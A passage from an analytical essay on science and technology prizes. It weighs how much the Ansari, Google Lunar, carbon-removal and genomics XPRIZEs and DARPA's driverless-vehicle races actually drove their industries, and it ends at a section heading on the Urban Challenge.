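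It is unclear whether SpaceShipOne was built because of the prize. The day before the June flight, Rutan told reporters it would be "the pinnacle of our program". Competing for the prize offered a good return, but according to The Space Review's *Waiting for the future for 15 years* (2019), it was not why he designed the craft or why Allen paid for it. Rutan later told Fox News (2009) that the two prize flights were a "well-done bonus" for his sponsor and employees. However, SpaceNews (2017) describes SpaceShipOne as a craft for winning the prize rather than for regular service, and the design closely matched the rules. Perhaps Allen would have paid for a spaceplane anyway, and the rules determined its design.

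### What the teams spent

The sponsor's own figures, in XPRIZE's *Mojave Aerospace Ventures Wins The Competition That Started It All*, are that 26 teams together spent over $100 million. If every team had had the same chance of winning, the entrant's calculation would have looked like this:

average spending = $100 million ÷ 26 = $3.85 million

expected winnings = $10 million ÷ 26 = $0.385 million

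The average team spent about $3.85 million, roughly ten times what it could expect to win. To break even on the purse alone, it would have needed a 38.5 percent chance of winning, but with 26 teams competing, the average chance could be no more than about 3.8 percent.

The total itself is uncertain. Ian Murphy, then the foundation's director of media relations, gave a much lower one in Scientific American's *Winner Takes All*, "a little over $60 million". Either way, Scaled Composites accounts for a large part of the money:

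| | If all teams spent $100 million | If all teams spent $60 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average per team | $3.85 million | $2.3 million |
| Average spending ÷ expected winnings | 10 | 6 |
| Scaled's share, at $30 million | 30% | 50% |
| Average for the other 25 teams | $2.8 million | $1.2 million |

Even the bottom row probably overstates what a typical losing team spent. Kay found that only three of the 26 teams made any kind of test flight. Two scheduled an attempt at the prize, and only Scaled went through with one. Among the losers, the video game programmer John Carmack put more than $1 million a year of his own money into Armadillo Aerospace, which he founded. A few teams like his could account for most of the remaining spending, with many of the others producing little beyond designs.

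Teams also differed in their odds of winning. A team with a 1 percent chance had expected winnings of $100,000, a small sum in rocketry. Kay's explanation is that entrants also wanted knowledge, credibility, a reputation and a place in the coming market for space tourism, and that these may have mattered more than the cash to unconventional entrants. Prize experts told him that serious entrants generally have their own money and goals beyond the contest.

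If Allen would have funded Rutan without the prize, his $30 million should not count toward the money the prize attracted. That leaves at most $70 million on the higher estimate of the total, or $30 million on the lower, which complicates the usual claim that a small purse attracts a much larger sum. Some of the other teams may also have planned to go ahead without the prize.

### After the award

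SpaceShipOne never went to space again. A year after the win it was hanging in the Smithsonian's air and space museum in Washington. Allen and Rutan could retire it because they already had a customer, Richard Branson's new company, Virgin Galactic. Virgin Galactic had agreed to license the technology and work with Scaled on a larger craft, SpaceShipTwo, and expected to begin flying passengers in late 2007.

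Jeff Foust, a space journalist who watched the June 2004 flight, has written every few years since about what became of the losing teams. By 2006, many had backed off or nearly disappeared. Canada's da Vinci Project, which the organisers had presented as Scaled's closest rival, had still not flown its vehicle. Rutan asked a conference that May, "What happened to the other X Prize players? Have they given up?"

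Murphy said the foundation later wished it had offered second and third prizes, so that companies close to success could keep working and finding investors. According to *SpaceShipOne plus two*, a second prize probably would not have helped much, because Scaled was so far ahead that the next team might have needed another year or longer, and the prize would have had to be large enough to keep that team going.

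By the fifth anniversary, people close to the contest disagreed about how many teams were left. Diamandis guessed that about a quarter of the 26 remained viable. Rick Tumlinson, a co-founder of the Space Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for commercial spaceflight, thought Scaled might be the only one. His view was premature, since Armadillo was still building rockets, but the field soon shrank further. Rocketplane, which had planned a tourist spaceplane, agreed with NASA in 2006 to develop a cargo rocket but could not raise its share of the money. NASA cancelled the agreement, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

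After ten years, none of the losing teams was still trying to fly people on suborbital trips, according to The Space Review's *Ten years later, still waiting for the future to arrive* (2014). Carmack put Armadillo into "hibernation mode" in 2013, after a rocket crashed and he had spent all the money he was willing to lose. Most of the original team then formed Exos Aerospace to build sounding rockets, which carry instruments on short flights to high altitude. They stayed together but moved to a related problem, as the MIT engineers did when they went from human-powered aircraft to robotic ones.

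Virgin Galactic was also late. It had decided to build a much bigger craft than SpaceShipOne, it had problems with the motor, and an accident during a propulsion test in July 2007 killed three Scaled employees. "What the hell happened? We got nothing done!" Rutan said in 2017, on a webcast with Diamandis to promote a book about SpaceShipOne. Diamandis agreed that the delay was "ridiculous".

No suborbital craft carried anyone to space between October 2004 and December 2018, when Virgin Galactic's pilots passed 80 km, the height at which the US government awards astronaut wings. By the fifteenth anniversary, only Virgin Galactic and Jeff Bezos's company, Blue Origin, were still in the business. Blue Origin's New Shepard, a capsule on top of a reusable rocket, began carrying people in July 2021. Virgin Galactic began commercial service in June 2023 with a SpaceShipTwo named Unity. The company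 flew Unity commercially seven times in a year, then retired it because it lost money and to concentrate on a cheaper successor that could fly more often.

In late 2026 neither Blue Origin nor Virgin Galactic is flying passengers. Blue Origin paused New Shepard in January for at least two years to work on its lunar plans, according to New Atlas' *Virgin Galactic's new rocket plane revives its bid for a space airline* (2026). Virgin Galactic unveiled the first of its new craft, Apeiron, on 28 October and carried it to New Mexico beneath an aircraft, but Apeiron has not yet flown on its own. The company had revenue of $134,000 and lost $56 million in the second quarter of 2026. In November it planned to make its first commercial flight early in the second quarter of 2027. Jspace News' *Virgin Galactic moves first commercial flight to early Q2 2027* (2026) reports that the company disclosed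 substantial doubt in its latest quarterly accounts about whether it can stay in business.

A lack of customers does not explain any of this. Dinner (2026), in *Virgin Galactic is finally revealing its new Delta-class spaceship this week*, reports that the first tickets cost about $200,000 and that nearly 700 people had reserved places by 2014. About 675 people are waiting now, and the most recent seats sold out at $750,000 each. In the entrant's calculation, *b* was there from the start, but *c* was far higher than anyone expected. The contest required only a prototype, and one that flies three times with a test pilot is far from a craft that can carry tourists safely every week.

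### The claim to have started an industry

XPRIZE claims much more for the contest. In its account of the winning team, it credits the prize with a $2 billion private space industry. On the prize's current web page, XPRIZE says that it "ignited the commercial space industry", which it values at $469 billion in one place and $496 billion in another. On its *About Us* page, XPRIZE puts the industry that the victory "launched" at $596 billion. Passenger flights of the kind the prize was meant to encourage make up almost none of that total.

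The same web page lists SpaceX and Blue Origin among the companies the contest sparked, but neither entered. XCOR Aerospace, which spent more than a decade designing suborbital spaceplanes before shelving the last of them in 2016, did not enter either. Tumlinson said in 2009 that apart from Scaled and Virgin Galactic, none of the surviving firms with a real chance had competed. He was wrong to include Armadillo among those that refused, since Foust lists it as a competitor, but he was right about the others.

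Blue Origin was founded in 2000 and SpaceX in 2002, after the prize was announced in 1996 but before anyone won it. The contest may have encouraged their founders, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. XPRIZE would need evidence from the founders themselves.

SpaceX was also solving a different problem. Some rough physics shows how different:

energy to lift 1 kg to 100 km ≈ 9.8 × 100,000 ≈ 1 million joules

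energy to bring 1 kg to orbital speed ≈ ½ × 7,800² ≈ 30 million joules

Reaching orbit takes about thirty times as much energy as a suborbital hop, not counting the extra fuel needed to lift the fuel itself. *Suborbital spaceflight's crossroads* concludes that SpaceShipOne and its successor are unlikely to evolve into an orbital launcher, and that SpaceX has had a far greater effect on the industry than any suborbital vehicle.

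SpaceX also had a different source of money, NASA. The Planetary Society's *Is a $2 Billion Prize for Landing on the Moon* puts the agency's contribution to the company's Falcon 9 rocket at nearly half a billion dollars, from a programme to develop cargo deliveries to the International Space Station. The Space Review's *SpaceShipOne, government one?* (2010) suggests that SpaceX might have developed the rocket without NASA, but later and with a different business case. No one has shown that the prize had nearly as large an effect.

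Diamandis defends the prize more modestly. He told Fox News that it had given private spaceflight credibility, helped clarify the regulations and brought in new investors, with over $1 billion invested in personal spaceflight between 2004 and 2009.

His case is stronger on regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American rocket launches, gave Scaled the world's first licence for a crewed suborbital flight, and XPRIZE says the win led the agency to rewrite its rules. Foust, who is not an advocate of the contest, concedes that suborbital vehicles may have helped bring about legislation supporting commercial launches. But if Rutan was going to fly anyway, Scaled would have needed a licence for its June flight even without the prize, and the FAA would have faced the same decision.

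The evidence that the prize won over investors is mixed. Even Tumlinson counted the win among three events that convinced them there was a market, along with a private takeover of the Russian space station Mir and Dennis Tito's trip to the International Space Station as a tourist. But in 2010 conventional investors were still wary of suborbital companies. By 2014 XCOR had raised about $30 million, while Virgin Galactic had several hundred million from Branson's group and an Abu Dhabi investment company. The winner seems to have gained most of the credibility from the prize. Branson had also announced his deal before the prize flights, so seeing the spaceplane fly in June, rather than the win, may have persuaded him.

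The contest may have drawn in people who never competed, the third of the four tests. Loretta Hidalgo Whitesides, who wrote the 2014 Scientific American article, met a Virgin Galactic intern who had watched SpaceShipOne fly at age 11 and was studying aerospace engineering at MIT. This is weak evidence, because it concerns only one intern and Whitesides was married to Virgin Galactic's chief executive at the time. But any lasting effect the prize had on people may well be among spectators like the intern, whom a count of surviving teams would not include.

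### The Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge

In 2006 the foundation began running a smaller contest, the Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge, for rocket vehicles that could take off and land vertically, as a craft would on the Moon. It had a more likely buyer than the Ansari XPRIZE had, because NASA, which supplied the $2 million in prize money, wanted such vehicles for its own lunar plans. *Entrepreneurial New Space*, a US government page, describes the goal as a lander that could ferry cargo or people between the Moon's surface and lunar orbit.

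The organisers had learned from the Ansari contest and offered second prizes. First and second prizes were $350,000 and $150,000 at the easier level, and $1 million and $500,000 at the harder one. The contest ran every year from 2006 to 2009, and nobody won in the first two years. Armadillo took first place at the easier level in 2008, with Masten Space Systems second. In 2009 Masten took first place at the harder level, with Armadillo second.

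Twelve teams entered the lander contest over its four years and spent an estimated $20 million. That was ten times the prize money, the same ratio as in the Ansari contest on the higher estimate. The work was spread much more evenly among the lander teams, most of which built and flew a vehicle, compared with three of the 26 Ansari teams. The task was cheaper, teams could adapt existing knowledge and components, and they could try again the following year. Kay reports that new startups made small but significant advances, such as new components, quicker development and greater efficiency.

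Kay studied both prizes through documents, questionnaires and interviews for a doctoral project supported by the National Science Foundation, and again in a book, *Technological Innovation and Prize Incentives*. His work is the most systematic comparison of the two, and he found that entrants differed enormously in effort, which an average would hide. It is less helpful on whether the work lasted. He chose contests already regarded as successes and took the $100 million figure from the XPRIZE Foundation. His report also came out in 2011, when Armadillo was still flying.

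After the last round, NASA awarded the winners, Masten and Armadillo, $475,000 for test flights under a programme that paid for scientific experiments to travel on commercial suborbital vehicles. The programme offered such companies a market besides tourism, which might also have helped them raise money. But the award was less than Carmack put into Armadillo in six months, and about a thousandth of what NASA contributed to SpaceX's rocket. Armadillo shut down its work four years after the final round.

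## The Google Lunar XPRIZE and the XPRIZE for carbon removal

Masten and Armadillo won prizes and then ran short of customers. Nobody won the main prize in the Google Lunar XPRIZE, but several entrants found somebody else to pay for a flight to the Moon.

The X Prize Foundation announced the Google Lunar XPRIZE in September 2007, with funding from Google. A privately funded team had to land a craft on the Moon, move at least 500 metres and send back high-definition video. The first team to succeed would get $20 million and the second $5 million, and smaller awards brought the total to $30 million.

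The foundation underestimated how long teams would need. The grand prize was supposed to drop to $15 million after 2012 and expire at the end of 2014, according to SpaceNews (2018). In December 2014, the foundation moved the deadline to the end of 2016, according to a headline in SpaceRef's *Google Lunar X Prize*. It later moved the deadline to 2017 and finally to 31 March 2018. It also dropped a rule requiring teams to launch by the end of 2017, according to *Eyes no longer on the prize* (Foust, 2018).

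The foundation also began to pay teams for progress, and in early 2015 five of them shared $5.25 million for testing their landing, driving and camera systems on Earth. The largest share, $1.75 million, went to Astrobotic, a Pittsburgh company that a Carnegie Mellon University roboticist had founded to enter the contest.

Two years later the foundation cut the 16 remaining teams to five finalists: SpaceIL from Israel, Team Hakuto from Japan, TeamIndus from India, Moon Express from the United States and the international Synergy Moon. Astrobotic was not among them. National Geographic (2017) called it a "noncontender" but reported that it was still building landers in a former steel-stamping plant.

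By the end of 2017, the $20 million prize was a poor reason to go to the Moon. SpaceIL was trying to raise another $30 million for its mission, so even with a certain win it would have lost $10 million on the remaining work, not counting what it had already spent. Bob Richards, the chief executive of Moon Express, wrote that the contest had "always been a sweetener" for his company and never its business case.

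In January 2018 the foundation announced that no finalist could launch in time, and Google let its offer lapse. The contest paid out $7.25 million, about a quarter of the purse, according to XPRIZE's *A New Era*. That includes $1 million that the foundation gave SpaceIL in 2019, after the contest ended.

The foundation estimated that the teams had raised $300 million. The company behind Hakuto, ispace, raised $90 million in December 2017, when it had almost no chance of winning. If the estimate includes that sum, nearly a third of the money came from investors who can hardly have expected ispace to win the prize.

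### Where the lunar teams went

| Entrant | After January 2018 | Who paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceIL | Crashed on the Moon in April 2019; major donors abandoned its second mission in 2023 | Mostly donors |
| ispace (Hakuto) | Crashed on the Moon in April 2023 and June 2025; planned further missions | Investors, commercial customers, part of a NASA contract |
| Astrobotic | Launched in January 2024, but a propellant leak ruled out a landing; kept building a larger lander | NASA and commercial customers |
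| TeamIndus | Never flew; its American partner gave up a NASA contract in 2019 | Investors |
| Moon Express | Never flew; NASA let it bid for deliveries but ordered none | Investors |
| Synergy Moon | Never flew | Its own members and partners |
| Part-Time Scientists (Germany) | Filed for insolvency in 2019; continued under a new owner and name | Sponsors, then the new owner |

*The demise of the Google Lunar X Prize* reports that, soon after the prize ended, a founding partner of Synergy Moon told Physics Today that his team would still send a mission to the Moon that year, but it did not. Puli, a small Hungarian entrant, did better by giving up on its own lander and becoming a supplier. Its water detector reached the Moon in March 2025 on another company's craft, which landed on its side.

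No former entrant had made a soft landing on the Moon by the end of 2025. Intuitive Machines became the first private firm to do so in February 2024, and Firefly Aerospace followed in March 2025. Neither Texas company had competed for the prize, though Firefly initially planned to use SpaceIL's lander design before developing its own.

Intuitive Machines never entered a team in the Google Lunar XPRIZE, and its founders came from NASA's Johnson Space Center and a NASA contractor. XPRIZE nevertheless describes the company as "founded by former competitors" and says the prize's impact "came full circle" with the company's landing.

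The contest still has a better record than the Ansari XPRIZE on the first of the four tests. Ten years after SpaceShipOne won, none of the losing teams was trying to fly people on suborbital trips, whereas ispace and Astrobotic were both still trying to land on the Moon, with other funding, seven years after Google's prize money lapsed. The prize arguably led to the founding of both companies. SpaceIL's three founders also set it up to enter the contest.

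### NASA's lunar deliveries

NASA began its Commercial Lunar Payload Services programme in 2018, within months of the final deadline. Under the programme, NASA pays a company a fixed price to carry scientific instruments to the Moon on a privately built and owned lander, and the company can sell the remaining space to others. In November 2018 NASA picked nine American companies that could bid for these orders. Five had a link to an XPRIZE: Astrobotic; Moon Express; OrbitBeyond, which planned to use TeamIndus's lander; the engineering firm Draper, which had ispace as a partner; and Masten, from the earlier lander contest.

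The programme gave the lunar teams a customer after the competition, which the Ansari teams never had. Astrobotic's first order, in 2019, was worth $79.5 million, almost four times the Google grand prize, and did not require the company to reach the Moon first.

NASA had begun helping earlier. In 2014 it signed unfunded agreements to support work on landers by Astrobotic, Masten and Moon Express, according to Air & Space Magazine's *And the Google Lunar XPRIZE Goes to… No One*. While it had no lander to sell, Astrobotic also earned income by selling technology to NASA and to companies. In a statement published by XPRIZE, it counts more than 50 such contracts, past and current.

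The delivery programme mattered more to some teams than to others. Astrobotic would probably not have reached the launch pad without it. Moon Express got onto NASA's list but never won an order and faded away. Masten won a $75.9 million order but went bankrupt in 2022, since a fixed price leaves the company to cover any overrun. Astrobotic bought what was left. As a Japanese company, ispace could not bid directly. It had raised its $90 million before the programme existed, and gained a share of a NASA order only in 2022, through Draper. SpaceIL funded its flight with donations.

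NASA's orders therefore explain why Astrobotic survived, but not why ispace did, since ispace found investors in Japan. XPRIZE says its former teams won more than $300 million in NASA contracts. It also claims that those teams helped inspire Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, but offers no evidence from anyone at NASA. More plausibly, the contest gave NASA a few more companies to choose from in 2018. NASA would have had suppliers without it, since the first two companies to land on the Moon had never entered.

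These companies have rival products and guard their designs. The contest left behind part of an industry, but little shared data and few shared tools that would help a newcomer.

### Carbon removal and its $100 million

In 2021, XPRIZE launched a contest for removing carbon dioxide from the air and oceans, with $100 million from Elon Musk's foundation. Unlike capture at a power station, carbon removal draws down carbon dioxide that is already in the air or oceans. Some companies filter it out of the air with machines. Others spread crushed basalt on farmland, where the rock reacts with carbon dioxide as it weathers, or heat crop waste into biochar, a charcoal that keeps its carbon in the soil.

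To win, a team had to remove more than 1,000 net tonnes of carbon dioxide in the final year, estimate the cost of removing a million tonnes a year, and show how it could eventually reach a billion. The storage had to last at least 100 years. In Kay's terms this was a best-in-class prize. Anyone could check whether a team had met the 1,000-tonne minimum, but judges had to assess the cost estimate and the path to a billion tonnes from models and plans.

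The money came in three stages:

$5 million (student teams) + $15 million (milestone awards) + $80 million (final awards) = $100 million

In April 2022, XPRIZE paid the milestone awards of $1 million each to 15 teams. By then 1,133 teams had entered and 287 were eligible for an award, according to illuminem (2022). Three of the 15 won money again at the end of the competition, but the grand prize winner was not one of the 15. Early judging can help promising teams keep going, but it is a poor way to predict which team will be best three years later.

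Mati Carbon, which spreads basalt on small farms in India, won the $50 million grand prize in April 2025. XPRIZE (2025) lists the runners-up as NetZero, which makes biochar in Brazil ($15 million), Vaulted Deep, which pumps organic waste deep underground in the United States ($8 million), and UNDO Carbon, which spreads crushed rock in Scotland and Canada ($5 million). Two more teams received $1 million each for coming closest to the standard with ocean and air-filtering methods, which implies that no finalist using those methods fully met it.

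Strefler, a member of the jury, objected to one of the four main awards in *Dissent on XPRIZE carbon removal for Vaulted Deep*, though she supported most of the decision. The prize had a threshold in tonnes, but picking the best entry still took judgement.

### Who buys the removed carbon

Carbon removal companies have no use for the carbon dioxide they store underground, so they sell credits that let buyers count the removal against their own emissions. Nearly all the buyers are large companies that have promised to cut their net emissions but are not legally required to buy credits.

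XPRIZE (2026) reports sales by the 136 teams that got furthest in the contest, and names Microsoft, Google, Salesforce, Stripe, Shopify, Meta, McKinsey, BCG and JP Morgan among the buyers. The totals need care:

credits sold, including future deliveries: 9,475,438 tonnes

carbon dioxide removed during the contest: 243,552 tonnes

The teams had sold about 39 tonnes for every tonne they had removed. Most of the sales are promises to deliver later, and such contracts commonly pay on delivery. They are valuable to a young company, which can show them to lenders or investors, but they aren't yet income.

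Companies had begun buying carbon removal before the prize existed. Stripe made its first purchases in 2020, and in January of that year Microsoft promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030. In April 2022 Stripe, Google's parent Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey started Frontier, which pledged $925 million for carbon removal by 2030. Frontier works much like Gavi's vaccine commitment, except that its members negotiate with each supplier instead of offering all of them one fixed price. Frontier's five founders are among the nine buyers XPRIZE names.

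The same month brought a $650 million investment in the Swiss company Climeworks and a new $350 million investment fund, as illuminem noted at the time. Together with Frontier, that comes to over $1.9 billion, nearly 20 times the purse, all during the contest's second year. By then, only about 40 companies were known to have ever sold carbon removal. Most of the growth since then probably did not come from the prize.

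XPRIZE could have spent its $100 million buying carbon removal, as Frontier does. Energy Connects' *Musk Foundation-Backed XPRIZE Awards $100 Million for Carbon Removal* puts the price of removal at hundreds of dollars a tonne. At an illustrative $300, the money would have bought some 333,000 tonnes, more than the 136 teams removed in four years. But a buyer in 2021 would have had few suppliers to choose from, and purchases would not have reached the student teams. The prize was the better way to find new entrants, though purchases are more suitable for keeping them.

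The carbon removal market is still tiny. BCG's *Science to Scale* puts deliveries at about 0.4 million tonnes in a year and the need by 2050 at 6 to 10 billion tonnes a year, which is 15,000 to 25,000 times as much. BCG also considers current prices untenable for many buyers, and as a buyer itself, it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the market's problems.

A company that earns money from something besides credits is less exposed to the carbon credit market. Latitude Media's *What the XPrize winners tell us about the state of carbon removal* reports that the winners had such income. Vaulted Deep's is easy to identify because the company is in the waste business, but Mati Carbon's is less clear because it gives farmers its basalt for free. Farmers might pay for it one day, since BCG reports yields 20 to 30 percent higher on Indian farms that use crushed rock, though that figure comes from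 the finalists' own submissions.

### Government support in 2025 and 2026

The American government was the other large payer. In 2021 Congress set aside $3.5 billion for regional hubs that would filter carbon dioxide from the air, and in 2022 it raised the tax credit for such plants to $180 a tonne. According to Scientific American, these subsidies and the corporate pledges set off a surge of new companies.

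By the time XPRIZE awarded the $100 million, federal money was scarce and under threat. The Department of Energy put the hubs under review in 2025, including the one planned for Louisiana, in which Heirloom, one of the 15 milestone winners, was a partner. Congress kept the tax credit, however, in its July 2025 budget law. Webber (2025), in *Elon Musk-backed XPRIZE just doled out $100 million to carbon-removal startups*, noted that the award came at an awkward time, while Musk's cost-cutting office was taking money from science agencies.

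The change hurt air-filtering companies most, because the hubs and the tax credit were for them. Crushed rock and biochar did not qualify for the credit, and three of the four main winners work largely outside the United States. They depend instead on companies continuing to buy carbon removal voluntarily, which had also become less certain. In April 2026 David Babson, who runs XPRIZE's climate work, acknowledged "headwinds facing carbon markets in 2026" and called for stronger demand. A companion post published with the same report, XPRIZE's *From Competition to Catalyst* (2026), describes global demand as accelerating. Babson's account is more believable because he acknowledged the problems despite having good reason to sound optimistic.

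By XPRIZE's count, dozens of the 1,334 teams that registered are running pilot projects or selling commercially. Even 100 teams would be only 7.5 percent of the total. A year after the award, it is too early to say how many of them can survive without the prize money. Mati Carbon has $50 million of it to spend before it needs other funding.

### What XPRIZE counts

XPRIZE publishes more about its former entrants than most prize sponsors do. It reports that the carbon removal teams filed 875 patents during the four-year contest, a rise of 958 percent in the annual rate, and raised $3.3 billion during and after it. It also says the purse "helped to catalyze" over $300 million of research and development that "may not have occurred otherwise".

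The patent figure sounds like strong evidence, so it is worth working through:

875 patents ÷ 4 years ≈ 219 a year during the contest

219 ÷ 10.58 ≈ 21 a year before it

A rise of 958 percent means that the new rate is 10.58 times the old one. But over half of the teams did not exist before the contest, so they could not have filed patents then. Suppose 100 older companies file a total of 20 patents a year. Then 100 new companies start up, and each files one patent a year to protect its first inventions. The total rises sixfold, from 20 to 120, even though the older companies file no more patents than before.

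The new companies' patents can be credited to the prize only if it led to the companies' founding. In 2025 XPRIZE claimed that half of the teams had "formed specifically to compete". A year later it reported that over half "were founded after the prize launched". This is a weaker claim, because the founders of a company started in May 2022, for example, may have been responding to the prize or to Frontier's $925 million commitment.

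To separate these causes, one would compare entrants with similar companies that stayed out:

effect of the prize = growth in entrants' patents ÷ growth in non-entrants' patents

If non-entrants' filings had grown eightfold over the same years, the prize would account for a factor of about 1.3 (10.58 ÷ 8) rather than the full 10.58. Even 1.3 could overstate the prize's effect, because companies with an invention to protect may have been more likely to enter. XPRIZE gives no comparison with non-entrants and might struggle to make one, because few similar companies remain outside a contest with 1,334 entrants.

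The $3.3 billion has the same weakness. XPRIZE divides it by the purse and calls the result a 33-fold "Prize-Purse Return on Investment". But the money belongs to the companies' investors, who expect to get it back, so it is not a return. The total also includes whatever the older companies would have raised anyway. The claim about research spending is the most useful of the three, because it is meant to describe work that would not have happened without the prize. It is also the most cautious and by far the smallest multiple, at three times the purse, which is within the range of two to ten that Kudymowa and colleagues guessed for large prizes.

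XPRIZE's totals for all its contests are harder to use. A seminar slide by Guyman, in *XPRIZE Water Scarcity*, gives 1,695 patents filed by its teams. XPRIZE's *Alumni* page gives more than 4,100, filed "during and after" the contests. Its press release *From Competition to Impact* (2026) gives 4,662 for an alumni network of 730 teams, and its *About Us* page credits its prizes with 9,745. Some of the spread may come from counting at different dates, or from counting only teams that joined the network. But XPRIZE does not explain whether its totals include failed applications, filings for the same invention in several countries, or patents on unrelated products. Including unrelated patents could raise the total a great deal if a large company or university enters a team.

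The patent count may also rise because XPRIZE helps teams with patenting. TerraDaily reports that Avanci, a patent-licensing company, has partnered with XPRIZE to advise its teams and alumni on protecting their inventions. This advice is useful to a small team, but it can lead to more patents from the same amount of research.

XPRIZE's financial claims have also changed. It has claimed $33 of impact for every dollar invested, then $60 in *We're in the Business of Breakthroughs* (2025), and then $62 in *Impact* (2026). Between the last two publications, the capital that had gone to competing teams rose by over $5.2 billion, from $7.6 billion to $12.83 billion. XPRIZE alumni raised only $2.6 billion in 2025, so teams in current contests may have raised the rest, or XPRIZE may have changed what it counts. The total "social and economic impact" rose by just $1 billion over the same period, from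 $31 billion to $32 billion, so the extra capital evidently was not simply added to it.

These figures show that many former entrants are still in business and can raise money. Whether a prize is responsible depends on what would have happened in the field without it. XPRIZE's founder answered that question in one case.

### The genomics prize that the market overtook

In 2006 the foundation announced the Archon Genomics XPRIZE, $10 million for the first team to accurately read 100 complete human genomes within ten days for no more than $10,000 each. Potential entrants complained about the deadline and unclear judging, according to a Slashdot post by sciencehabit, *XPrize Pulls Plug On $10 Million Genomics Competition*. In October 2011 the foundation extended the time limit to 30 days but cut the price limit to $1,000 per genome, and chose the genomes of 100 people aged 100 or more.

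Only two teams registered: Ion Torrent, a maker of sequencing machines, and a group under the geneticist George Church at Harvard's Wyss Institute. In August 2013, weeks before the contest was due to start, the foundation cancelled it and returned the $10 million to the donors, Stewart and Marilyn Blusson. It was the first XPRIZE the foundation had cancelled.

Peter Diamandis explained why in HuffPost's *Outpaced by Innovation*. Sequencing was getting cheaper and faster "independent of our competition", and companies could already read a genome in a few days for less than $5,000. That price met the 2006 limit but not the later one of $1,000. The industry had not yet reached the goal, but it was heading there without the prize.

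The purse was large enough. At the limit of $1,000 per genome, sequencing all 100 genomes would have cost at most $100,000, a hundredth of the prize. But companies that made sequencing machines already had laboratories waiting to buy them, and the US National Institutes of Health had been awarding grants for research towards a $1,000 genome since 2004. Each improvement brought in sales with or without a contest. Entering meant diverting machines and staff for a month and risking public failure on an accuracy test.

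Buyers keep people working on a technology after a prize ends, but a prize adds little if buyers are already spending heavily. There was no such market for lunar landers in 2007, but one was starting to form for carbon removal in 2021, so it is hard to tell how much credit the carbon removal prize deserves.

At the time, with two teams registered, Diamandis claimed only that the contest had drawn attention to the need for cheap, medical-grade genomes. XPRIZE now presents the contest as a sign that bold challenges can speed up progress until advances elsewhere overtake them.

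The contest left some resources that others could use. The foundation had collected blood from more than 100 centenarians and grown cell lines to preserve their DNA, and it planned to publish the sequences. With money from the Templeton Foundation, it had also produced a method for checking the quality of a whole genome sequence. Both might have helped a newcomer, but the field had already become large and well funded without the prize.

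## The DARPA Grand and Urban Challenges and autonomous driving

Researchers had long been working on driverless vehicles by 2003, partly with funding from DARPA, which offered the prize. The vehicles still had almost no customers, unlike gene sequencing, which already had paying customers when its prize began.

### Before the first race

In the mid-1980s DARPA funded the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled machine that used a camera to follow a road near Denver, at first no faster than walking pace. Carnegie Mellon University built its first Navlab vans at about the same time, partly with DARPA money. In Germany the engineer Ernst Dickmanns fitted cars with cameras and computers. In 1995 one of his cars, a Mercedes, drove from Munich to Denmark and back largely under computer control, sometimes at over 170 km/h. That year a Navlab car also steered itself for about 98 percent of a trip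 across the United States, while the two researchers on board worked the pedals.

Chris Urmson, who later led Carnegie Mellon's team in the 2007 race, writes in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2015) that a government and industry consortium successfully demonstrated automated highway driving in 1997, after which most research on road driving faded. Research money moved to military vehicles, and carmakers slowly turned pieces of the technology into driver aids such as adaptive cruise control. The field had already produced working cars, but it shrank because nobody wanted to pay for the next stage.

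Off-road driving was further behind. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) found only a small number of research groups, whose prototypes often moved very slowly. Congress had set a goal of making a third of the military's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, which a National Research Council committee judged impossible in 2002. DARPA decided to hold a race, and the first aim it listed was to increase the number of people working on the problem. It is therefore fair to judge the races by the research community they left.

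### The desert races

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Finalists | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 60 miles of streets, in traffic |
| Prizes | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |
| Finishers | None | 5 | 6 |
| Best result | 7.4 miles | Stanley (Stanford), 6 hours 53 minutes | Boss (Carnegie Mellon), just over 4 hours |

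In the March 2004 race, two of the 15 finalists withdrew before the start and four more failed in or just outside the starting area. One drove in a circle and another hit a wall. Sandstorm, Carnegie Mellon's converted Humvee, got the farthest before it veered off a mountain switchback and caught on a bank of earth. A rock the size of a football stopped another vehicle at mile 6, and a truck called TerraMax kept backing away from bushes. Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic*, still count the race as a technical success because the leading vehicles sustained speeds that nobody had demonstrated before. They were competitors, but the results of the next race support their judgment.

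DARPA held the race again in 2005, on a new route and with double the prize money. In its report to Congress, DARPA (2006) counts 35 returning teams among the 195 applicants, so about two-thirds of the 2004 applicants did not return. The other 160 applicants in 2005 were new. At least 21 of the 23 finalists beat Sandstorm's 7.4 miles, and the team ranked in the middle covered 26 miles.

Five vehicles completed the course, including Sandstorm, which went 132 miles 19 months after getting stuck on the bank of earth. The fourth, Kat-5, belonged to a team funded by a Louisiana insurance company. The fifth, TerraMax, averaged 10.2 miles an hour, which implies about 13 hours of driving, well over the ten-hour limit.

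Stanford's winning car, Stanley, was a Volkswagen with five laser scanners on its roof. They measured the ground accurately, but only about 26 metres ahead, and a fast car needs more room than that to stop. A rough calculation for 40 miles an hour, assuming braking of 5 metres per second squared on loose ground, shows the difficulty:

speed ≈ 18 metres per second

distance covered in a 0.3-second reaction ≈ 18 × 0.3 ≈ 5 metres

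braking distance ≈ 18² ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 32 metres

total ≈ 37 metres

The Stanford team solved this problem by using the lasers to train the camera software, as its leader, Sebastian Thrun, explains in *Toward Robotic Cars*. The lasers identified a safe patch of ground directly in front of the car, and the software recorded how that patch looked in the camera image. It then marked anything farther away with a similar colour and texture as drivable. This extended the car's view by up to 200 metres, and repeating the process ten times a second let the software adapt when the surface changed. The car, Stanley, also used a learned model of bumpiness to determine when to slow down.

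Several of the other successful teams depended more on preparation. DARPA gave out the exact route two hours before the start, and these teams combined it with aerial images to predict the terrain. Urmson says merging such maps with a vehicle's own sensor data was new at the time.

### The Urban Challenge

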